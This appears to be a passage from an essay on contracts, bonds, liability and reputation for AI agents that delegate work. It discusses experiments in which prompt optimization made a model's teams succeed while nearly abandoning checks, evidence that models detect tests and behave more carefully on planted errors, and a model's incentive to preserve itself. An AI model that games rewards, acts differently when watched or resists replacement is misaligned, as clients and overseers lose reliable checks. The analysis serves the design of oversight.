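| 0.10 | 98.9% | 90.0% | 26.7% |
| 0.15 | 98.9% | 86.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.30 | 70.0% | 45.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.40 | 4.4% | 13.3% | 0% |

Fable 5's teams never succeeded at any query cost. Even when queries were free, its findings led the other agent to choose correctly in only 5.6 percent of cases. Fable 5 was not simply failing to produce a valid move, since it answered the easy question correctly every time when queries cost 0.40.

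Sol had followed the payoffs strictly in the scripted test, but now it queried more than self-interest required. If both agents query, neither can gain by stopping as long as querying costs 0.15 or less. Between 0.15 and 0.30, both are still better off if both query than if neither does, but each would gain by leaving the querying to the other. At a cost of 0.25, Sol still queried about 80 percent of the time.

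The objection is therefore half right. Training can make a model check another agent's work even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, but good behavior in one setting is weak evidence of good behavior in another. In the scripted test, the model was told exactly what harm would follow if it didn't query. A subcontracting agent usually has to work that out for itself, as the models had to in the full game.

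Training for good results can nearly eliminate the checking. Malenfant used an optimization program to rewrite the models' prompts to score higher. The success rate of Muse Spark 1.1's teams rose from 22.2 percent to 100 percent, while its query rate fell from 51.1 percent to 0.3 percent. In the standard game, the highest-valued option was always the unsafe one, and the new prompts told the model to avoid it. When Malenfant broke that pattern, teams using the same prompts succeeded only 12.5 percent of the time, and their success rate was zero when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one.

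A client who judged this team by its results would have thought it careful until conditions changed. Malenfant also tried an optimization method that rewarded a query only if the result was better than in a replay without the query. With the prompts this method produced, Muse Spark queried and succeeded every time under all three patterns. What an operator chooses to reward in training can therefore matter as much as the share it receives.

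A stake can still influence an agent through its operator. An operator that will lose money if a report is wrong can tell its agent so, and a model like Sol would probably act on that. The operator also sets the computing budget, so it can cut back on checking that the model would otherwise have done.

### When the agent also chooses the model

An operator can save money by using a cheaper model or by leaving out a check. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an agent that chooses a model and how many tokens (the units of text that models process) to spend on a task. The client sees only the quality of the result and pays the agent a share α of its value.

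In their model, more tokens improve accuracy, but by less and less. After a short start-up period in which the model produces no answers, spending x tokens gives an accuracy of

M(1 − e^(−rx)),

where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and r is how fast it gets there. The agent stops when another token would cost more than its share of the improvement. If a token costs c, accuracy at that point is M(1 − τ/α), where τ = c/(Mr). As in Gorton and Pennacchi's model of loan sales, a smaller share means less effort. But there is also a threshold share at which the agent switches to the better model, and there the quality of the work jumps.

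Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curves to small open models answering math problems. In one pair, the cheaper model could reach 50 percent accuracy and the more expensive one 82 percent. Suppose each percentage point of accuracy is worth $1 to the client. If the agent's share is just under 36.7 percent, it uses the cheaper model and gets about 47 percent of the problems right. At 36.7 percent, it switches to the more expensive model and gets about 70 percent right. The client does best by offering 36.7 percent and keeps about $44.60. If it settled for the cheaper model, its best offer would be 13.7 percent, and it would keep $37.20.

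In the other pairs of models where a switch occurred on the math problems, the predicted threshold ranged from 26 to 73 percent. These figures depend heavily on the price of the better model, and Sreenivas and Larson mostly chose that price so that a switch would occur.

In this example, a learning algorithm acting as the agent switched models at a share of 40.9 percent, fairly close to the prediction. When Sreenivas and Larson used large language models as the agent instead, the language models chose the better model more often as the share rose, but the shift was less sharp, and they used too few tokens. Like Malenfant's results, this suggests that language models respond to a share, though not always by the right amount.

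A client could do better if the agent paid it for the job in advance and then kept everything the work was worth. The agent would bear the full cost of a poor choice, so it would choose the best model and the right number of tokens. In the math example, Sreenivas and Larson's formulas imply that the client could charge about $61.70, which is $17 more than it gets by offering a share. About $14 of that difference is profit the agent would make under the share contract, and the other $3 is value lost because the share leads to weaker effort. But the agent would need $61.70 up front. Sreenivas and Larson show that if it can't pay anything in advance, the best contract is again a plain share.

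All of this assumes that the client can measure quality for free. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which inspection uses up the whole gain. Using a good model costs the provider $1 and produces work worth $2, but the client has to spend $1 to find out whether the provider used it. After paying for the inspection and reimbursing the provider, the client has nothing left. The paper suggests first checking a cheap sign of quality, such as the length of an answer, and paying for a close inspection only when that check gives certain results.

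A client can also leave partway through, unlike the buyer of a loan participation. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* how this can ruin a sensible contract. Suppose a client pays for each success but needs only one and leaves after getting it. On a benchmark they cite, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 percent, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much. Even allowing for Sonnet's extra attempts, the provider would spend about 2.8 times as much to earn the one payment with Opus, so it would use Sonnet.

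Paying only for an unbroken run of successes also fails, because if the client leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid and so has no reason to use the better model. Velasevic and colleagues instead base the payment on how strongly all the results so far point to the better model rather than the cheaper one. The provider then prefers the better model no matter when the client leaves, but the client must be ready to pay more if the two models are hard to tell apart.

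### Who can pay for a failure

The subcontracting agent in the market report example needs $16.67 at risk, and its fee can count toward that amount. If the fee were $20, the client could hold it back until the report proved sound, and the threat of losing it would be enough. If the fee were $5, losing it would not be enough, so the operator would also have to post a bond of $11.67, deposited in advance and forfeited if the report failed a stated test. A careful agent would still lose the $16.67 on 4 percent of its jobs because the check misses some errors, which would add an average of about 67 cents to the cost of each job.

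*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a system of this kind, called the Agentic Risk Standard. The client's fee goes into escrow, and the agent's side receives it only after the work passes an evaluation. If the agent will handle the client's money, the service provider posts collateral first, and the client can also buy cover from an underwriter. The paper compares the system with performance bonds in construction, which make an insurer or other guarantor liable if the contractor fails to do the job. An underwriter that has to pay for failures has a reason to examine the operator's methods. But if the operator itself bought insurance at a price that did not depend on how careful it was, it would lose its reason to check, as a bank does when it buys a credit default swap.

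Some proposals give the agent money of its own. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that the law could require agents to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might cause. It calls this a digital peculium, after the Roman term for property that a slave managed but the master owned. The comparison fits because someone other than the agent has to supply the capital and will lose it if the agent fails.

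Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, describe a blockchain system in which agents put up stakes, but each agent also has a registered human owner who receives its rewards and penalties. They therefore expect owners to keep their agents in line, and they assume that most owners are reasonable.

Even without a bond, a client may be able to sue the operator, so an operator can have more at stake than it chose to risk. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a court is likely to treat an agent as the instrument of the company that deployed it and hold the company to what the agent does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the example of a bank's payments agent that settles a payment with a corporate customer's agent. The payment binds both companies, even though the limits on each agent's authority are in documents that neither agent can read while working.

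European law is also extending the liability of makers of AI systems. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software and makes producers liable for defects even if they were not at fault, including defects that arise from what a system learns after release. EU countries must write it into national law by December 2026. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains, a court will presume a defect if the claimant shows damage and the defendant withholds technical evidence the court has ordered it to produce. But the European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive.

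*Operational Agency* (2026) questions whether existing law is enough, arguing that the usual rules for holding one party liable for another's wrongs depend on that party's state of mind and fail when an AI system acts on its own. An operator may not know that its agent has hired others, since some commercial tools create teams of agents from a single instruction. The paper proposes instead to hold developers responsible for harm that follows from the risks they built into a system. The problem is probably worse for outsiders harmed by the work than for a client, who can rely on a contract with the operator.

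Other proposals would assign responsibility in advance. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes making an agent that delegates a task liable for any violations by the agent it hires, which should encourage it to choose carefully. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would make the agent's provider responsible for actions outside the agent's authority, and the account holder responsible for fraudulent instructions. Providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification.

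Like a bank's guarantee, liability can create enough incentive even if clients often fail to collect. An operator that owes the full $65 for an error in the market report has enough incentive if it expects to pay for at least 25.6 percent of errors. Even a solvent operator might escape payment if the client never notices the error or if suing would cost more than $65. Liability therefore suits large jobs better, and escrow or a bond suits small ones.

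*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming an arbitrator and allowing a cancellation period for high-value commitments, but points out that these remedies work only at human speed. It also suggests that agents could make enforceable promises using smart contracts, which are programs that can automatically make a payment or forfeit a deposit.

A large operator's promises are not necessarily safer than a small one's. Diamond's banker could do without capital because the loans were independent, but copies of one model can make the same mistake on every similar job. An operator that had promised to pay $16.67 for each failure could owe $166,700 if one such mistake ruined 10,000 jobs. Posting bonds would have set that money aside before the jobs began.

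### Why shares run out in a long chain

The hired agent may hire another agent, which may hire a third. Every agent that must check the next one's work needs a stake. If the stakes are all shares of one final payoff, they can't add up to more than it, which limits the length of the chain.

If each monitor needs 25.6 percent of the payoff, as with Loan A, the payoff can support three monitors, who together take 77 percent. A fourth would bring the total to more than 102 percent. If each needs 10.3 percent, as with Loan B, it can support nine, who together take about 93 percent. These limits are arithmetic based on Winton and Yerramilli's formula, not results from their paper.

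The arithmetic assumes that every check costs the same and adds the same amount to the chance of success when all the other monitors do their checks. It also assumes that the client can judge only the final result and nobody puts in outside money. Giving the monitors first-loss pieces would not raise the limit, because an error in the market report destroys $65 and each monitor has to lose $16.67 of it, which is enough for only three monitors.

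Even fewer monitors can share a payoff if they check the same work. Suppose two agents check the market report, and each independently catches 60 percent of the errors. The first check reduces the chance of an error from 10 percent to 4 percent, and the second reduces it to 1.6 percent. The second check adds $1.56 in value and costs $1, so it is worth making. But when each agent expects the other to check, its own check prevents only 2.4 errors in every 100 reports. Each agent therefore needs a 64 percent share to make checking worthwhile, and the two together would need 128 percent. Three monitors can share Loan A's payoff only if they check different parts of the work. If the client can test each part separately, it can tie a separate payment to each, and the chain can then be longer.

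Long chains also require more trust between agents. In the larger groups that Malenfant tested, the reward for team success stayed at 0.50 points per agent, but an agent received it only if everyone chose correctly. With a query cost of 0.10, an agent interested only in points should query if it thinks there is at least a 90 percent chance that all the others will. That means being 90 percent sure of the one partner in a group of two, but 98.8 percent sure of each of the nine partners in a group of ten, if they act independently.

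Opus 4.8 queried 90 percent of the time in groups of two but only 14.7 percent in groups of ten. Sol still queried 96 percent of the time in groups of ten, but all ten agents chose correctly in only 68.9 percent of games, about what we would expect if each agent had a 4 percent chance of choosing incorrectly.

In 1982 Bengt Holmström published the general theory behind the limit on shares. As Malenfant summarizes it, if nobody can observe individual effort and a team must divide exactly what it produces, then in general no way of dividing the output will lead every member to make the efficient effort. Each member is like a bank that keeps only part of its loan. Penalties that members pay from outside the shared output can solve this, because the members can then lose more in total than a failure destroys.

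Bonds are one such penalty. If four monitors each post $16.67, they can together lose $66.67 after an error that destroys only $65, and ten can lose $166.67. The chain can then be as long as the operators can afford, provided each extra check is worth its cost.

But the client should not receive all the forfeited money. With four bonds, a faulty report would leave the client with $50 of value and $66.67 in cash, a total of $1.67 more than a sound report is worth. With ten bonds, the client would gain more than $100 from an error, so it would have a strong reason to claim one. Any money beyond the client's loss should go to someone who has no say in whether the report passes.

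Agreements between operators in the chain to compensate one another do not have the same effect as bonds. If the hired agent's operator repays everything that the subcontracting agent's operator owes the client, the $65 loss falls on the hired agent's operator. The subcontracting agent's operator then loses nothing from an error, so its agent has no reason to check.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes "liability firebreaks" for long chains, because a human user can't be expected to audit agents several steps away. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. If it accepts, the client knows whom to claim from, but without outside money the agents can still divide only $65 of losses among themselves. If it stops, the client can decide whether another layer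 of agents is worth the bonds it would require.

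## Whether an AI agent can have a reputation or be checked

An operator that can't afford a bond could put future income at risk instead, as a bank does when it relies on its reputation. In Winton and Yerramilli's model, a default lowers the price a bank gets for the next loan it sells, and the bank can't avoid this by starting again under another name. An operator might avoid a similar penalty by giving its agent a new name, which costs almost nothing.

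### What a new name is worth

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in early online communities. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 points and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up the full history of a name, but new names are free. If people cooperate with newcomers, a cheat can take the extra point, change names and cheat again in the next round.

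Cheating no longer brings a net gain if newcomers must let established members take advantage of them for a while. A newcomer who cooperates with a veteran who cheats gets −1 instead of 1, so a cheat who starts again under a new name loses 2 points, more than the cheating gained. Honest newcomers lose these points too, because nobody can distinguish them from cheats with new names. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement achieves much more cooperation in a large community where a few members are malicious or make occasional mistakes. For example, if everyone stopped cooperating after any offense, one mistyped key would end cooperation throughout the community.

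Newcomers must therefore get no better treatment than offenders. For a $100 job with Loan B's figures, clients would pay $111.80 to an agent with a clean record and $105.10 to one whose last job had failed. If newcomers got the higher price and new names were free, every agent would change its name after a failure, and a clean record would be worth nothing. If newcomers got the lower price, an honest one would earn $6.70 less on its first job than an agent with a clean record. Its client would also get less reliable work, because an agent in that position checks only 31 percent of the time.

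A fee for each new name could replace the dues. The agent will check its work only if a clean record is worth about $7 to it, so with a $7 fee, clients could pay newcomers the full price. Friedman and Resnick object that fees exclude people who have little to gain from joining. They prefer certificates from an issuer that gives each person only one per community and keeps their identity private.

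A similar approach for AI agents would tie each one to a person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes credentials that let outsiders verify that an agent is acting for a specific person with that person's permission. The credentials would make a new name less useful to an offender if clients checked the person's record as well as the agent's.

### Losing a name by chance

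An identity can also disappear for reasons unrelated to its record, such as the closure of a marketplace. Suppose it survives to the next period with probability s, whatever its record. The agent then benefits from a clean record only with probability s, so the condition for reputation to work becomes

m ≤ δsΔA.

For Loan B, this means δs must be at least 0.651. If δ is 0.95, s must be at least 69 percent, so an identity that lasts a little over three periods on average is durable enough. For Loan A, no survival rate is high enough, because reputation fails even when the identity is permanent.

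A period here is the time clients take to learn how a job turned out and act on it. If an identity has a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day, and we ignore discounting, clients have about six weeks to do both.

Reputation works less well when operators abandon names deliberately than when names are lost by chance. Chance removes clean and failed records alike, so a clean record keeps part of its value. An operator that chooses when to abandon a name will keep the clean records and drop the failed ones. The survival rate alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. If 90 percent of the names in a market survive each period, reputation may work well there, or the missing 10 percent may be exactly the agents that failed.

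### One large betrayal

The agents considered so far save a little money by neglecting a job, but an agent that handles clients' money could steal it. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that can either keep earning fees or steal once, lose its reputation and start again.

Reputation in the model consists of an average score and the length of the record behind it. A higher score and a longer record both attract more business. In the numerical examples, both measures run from 0 to 1, and the volume of business is the square root of their product. An agent with a perfect score but only a hundredth of a full record gets a tenth of the business it would get with a full record.

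The agent earns a fee f on each dollar it handles, or it can steal a fraction θ. If each job barely changes the agent's reputation, honest work on a volume of v dollars per period is worth fv/(1 − δ), while theft brings in θv immediately. More business therefore makes theft more tempting if

θ(1 − δ) > f.

Gatta and colleagues use a fee of 6 percent and let the agent steal 70 percent. With a δ of 0.9, honest work is worth $60 to an agent that handles $100 a period, and theft is worth $70. At $1,000 a period, the values are $600 and $700. Suppose a new identity costs $50 to establish and then handles only $10 a period. The smaller agent stays honest because the extra $10 from theft doesn't cover the cost of starting again, but the larger agent steals, as does any agent that handles more than about $450 a period. A fixed reset cost therefore deters only small agents, and a good reputation makes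 an agent large. If δ is 0.95, honest work at $1,000 a period is worth $1,200, compared with $700 from theft, so more business strengthens the incentive to stay honest.

An agent also keeps some of its business after a theft if the theft lowers its score but leaves its long record intact. Gatta and colleagues find that such an agent generally steals in more situations than one that would have to start from nothing. After a theft, an agent that can choose will keep its old name or take a new one, whichever brings in more business, so clients have to make both options unattractive.

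A deposit can deter the larger agent from stealing. Suppose it must deposit 20 percent of the money it handles and loses the deposit if it steals. Theft would then bring in only $500. If tying up the deposit costs 3 percent a period, the agent's honest income falls from $60 to $54 a period. That income is worth $540, which is more than the agent would get by stealing, so it stays honest. A deposit of about 14 percent would be enough to stop the temptation from growing with the agent's business.

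The honest agent pays $6 a period, a tenth of its fees, although it never steals. Gatta and colleagues also find that honest agents put less effort into quality when the required stake is larger, because attracting more business is worth less to them. When deposits are expensive to maintain, a larger deposit can make an agent with a lot of business more tempted to steal, though within the limits of their model this never leads an honest agent to steal. They suggest paying interest on deposits or accepting assets with few other uses as deposits.

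In the model, theft always damages the agent's reputation, and feedback accurately reflects the quality of its work. The model therefore leaves out the main problem with a bank's reputation, which is that careful work can also fail.

### The public registries

Gatta and colleagues have in mind standards for the Ethereum blockchain and compatible networks. ERC-8004 defines three public registries. The first gives each agent an identity token that can link to a description of its services, the second collects numerical feedback from clients, and the third is for the results of independent checks. ERC-8183, a draft standard, adds escrow. The client deposits the payment, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the money or refund it. The identity registry records which blockchain address controls an agent but not which person or company is behind it.

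*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the ERC-8004 registries on three networks from their launch in early 2026 to May 13.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
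| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The study flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts, but the largest groups also gave similar scores to long lists of agents. Owners can't rate their own agents directly, but they can open a new account and rate them from there.

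The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of ratings that have practically no upper or lower limit. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. The standard includes a warning that clients should choose which reviewers to count, but the services that would help them do so do not yet exist. No one had launched the registry for independent checks on these networks either.

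Little money depended on the scores. On Base, the median agent had received 70 cents in payments that the study could trace. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counts 530,266 registrations on 16 networks by September 2026. It also counts 432,913 payments on Base through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for services, but describes the economic activity as limited. None of these figures cover ERC-8183 use.

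Xiong and colleagues recommend linking each rating to a real payment, replacing the average with a median or similar measure, and limiting the combined influence of accounts funded from the same source. Without the last measure, an operator could pay its own agent from a second account, get the money back and post a rating with genuine proof of payment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out two problems that these changes would not solve. An agent can improve its record by accepting only easy jobs, and a client can falsely report failures to damage a competitor.

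### Whose reputation it is

A record of past work can encourage care from whoever will lose money if the record gets worse, and it can help clients predict the quality of the next job. A bank's record usually does both. With an AI agent, the operator loses the money, but the quality of the work also depends on the model, its instructions and the checks the operator pays for.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) suggests that an agent's identity should link its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and its past behavior. If the operator replaces the model, the old results are still evidence of how the operator treats clients, but they are less useful for predicting how well the agent will work. Knowing the model's name is not enough either, because in Malenfant's experiments one model did almost no checking after it was given new instructions.

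Suppose clients judge each new model version afresh and learn a job's results after a month, and that upgrades come every six months on average. If upgrades came at random, a record would survive from one month to the next about 83 percent of the time, which is enough for Loan B. But the operator chooses when to upgrade, so it has no reason to protect its record in the last month before a planned upgrade. It could also upgrade immediately after a failure, erasing its record as a new name would.

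Copies create the opposite problem, because one operator can have many records. An unchecked job with Loan B's figures succeeds 80 percent of the time, so a careless agent has about an 11 percent chance of ten successes in a row. An operator that launches 20 careless copies under separate names can expect about two to have perfect records after ten jobs. It can advertise those two and abandon the rest. If clients could see that all 20 had the same operator, they could judge it by all 200 results.

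An operator can also sell an agent's record, because ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens. Work by Steven Tadelis, cited by Friedman and Resnick, suggests that a seller about to leave the market has a reason to keep behaving well if it can sell its good name, but that less skilled sellers may buy such names.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models a personal agent that works for the same user for weeks and itself values future rewards. Su proposes linking the agent's computing budget, permissions and other resources to its verified results. The agent's discount factor, the weight it gives future rewards, depends on whether it keeps its identity and memory. If the user replaces the agent, the factor is zero, so later rewards can't motivate effort now. Better verification and larger bonuses lower the discount factor needed to sustain high effort.

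In Su's experiment with two language models and 60 tasks, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. A policy that controlled the resources available to the models raised their success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. The operator decides how much to spend on a job, so this result supports attaching the reputation to the operator. Su tested the longer-term incentives only in a simulation with the agent's response to them built in, so the results don't show that a real model would work harder to protect its identity. Su also acknowledges that such a system must limit any incentive for the agent to preserve itself.

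When agents work in a chain, a client who sees only the finished work can credit the wrong agent. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. In one example, an agent is right about 67 percent of the time and a reviewer catches 70 percent of its errors, so 90 percent of the finished work is correct. A client who sees only the finished work might hire the first agent without the reviewer and get work that is right only about 67 percent of the time. To avoid this, the subcontracting agent would have to record results both before and after corrections.

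### Signed reports along the chain

If reputation is unreliable, the client can try to check the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* considers a chain in which agent A hires agent B, which hires agent C. A has no contract with C, and B may not want to reveal its supplier, so A can't easily monitor C. Instead, B checks C's work and sends A a signed report, which might include a quality score and the amount of computing used. A then examines B's own work and the evidence that B properly checked C's. In a longer chain, each agent sends the agent that hired it all the signed reports from further down the chain.

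A has to trust B's ability to check C, much as the buyer of a loan participation relies on the bank to examine the borrower's books. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests having an independent party certify B's methods.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a design in which both operators sign when one delegates work to the other, so a hired agent can't prove its role with its own signature alone. In a test of 30 tasks, signing raised the average time only from 771 to 813 milliseconds. The signatures establish which operator released an output and whether both sides authorized each handover, but not whether the output is correct. An operator could still sign a report on a check that was never made.

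A signed report still helps, because a false one is evidence against B. Suppose, as in the market report example, that B can save $1 by skipping the check. If A investigates one job in 20 and can always tell whether B did the check, a penalty of $20 is enough to deter B. If each investigation costs $1, this would add an average of 5 cents to the cost of each job. A careful agent would never pay the penalty, but it would sometimes lose the bond described earlier.

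### Logs, tests and proofs

Investigating a job this way requires evidence of what B did. An AI agent can leave a much fuller record than a loan officer, including every document it opened, every program it ran and every token it used. But an agent can use tokens without doing useful work. Its written reasoning also may not match how it reached its answer, so a log from the machine that ran the agent is better evidence than the agent's own account.

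*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes two stronger methods. Secure hardware can show a client that it is running the agreed software without changes. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a program processed some data correctly without revealing the data. Both can help show that B ran a particular check, but not that the check was good. Similarly, a bank could keep complete records of its loan reviews even if its staff can't recognize a firm in trouble.

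A client can test an agent's output without measuring its effort. If the output is a program, the client can run it on a set of examples, however many tokens the agent used. But such tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. The optimized teams in Malenfant's experiments succeeded every time until the pattern changed.

A machine-checked proof can cover every case within a stated range. It might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists formal code verification and mathematical proofs as work whose results a client can check automatically. Such proofs used to take experts years to write. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

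A client who can check the proof doesn't need to trust the agent that wrote it, however long the chain of subcontractors. For the property the proof covers, the agent needs no stake or reputation, and the client can withhold payment until the proof passes. But a program that never has a memory error can still give wrong answers. If a subcontracting agent decides which properties to prove, it could choose ones that are easy to prove rather than ones that matter. The client must then check that choice, which is usually less work than checking the whole program but still requires judgment.

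### Work that resists both kinds of check

*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends dividing a task until the client can verify each piece. This works well for software with clear requirements, but less well for open-ended research or for a logo, whose quality is a matter of taste. A client can verify every figure in a market report and still not know whether its five-year forecast is sound. The log shows what the agent read, but not how well it weighed the evidence. By the time the result is known, the operator may have replaced the agent several times, and even a sensible forecast can turn out wrong.

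Another proposal is to have several agents judge the work and to reward those that agree with the majority. But if they are copies of one model, they may all make the same mistake, and the reward gives each a reason to predict the others' answers rather than find the right one.

When an agent reports that it found no problems, the client can't easily tell how carefully it looked. The client could plant known errors and see whether the agent catches them. But *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites evidence that leading models can sometimes detect when someone is testing them, so an agent might be more careful with the planted errors than with real ones.

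Rare failures make it hard to judge an agent's care for a similar reason. Suppose a security check cuts the chance of a serious failure from two in 1,000 jobs to one in 1,000. If failures are independent, an agent that skipped every check would still have a 41 percent chance of at most one failure in 1,000 jobs. A client would need about 10,000 jobs to tell it fairly reliably from a careful agent, and the operator might well have changed the model by then.
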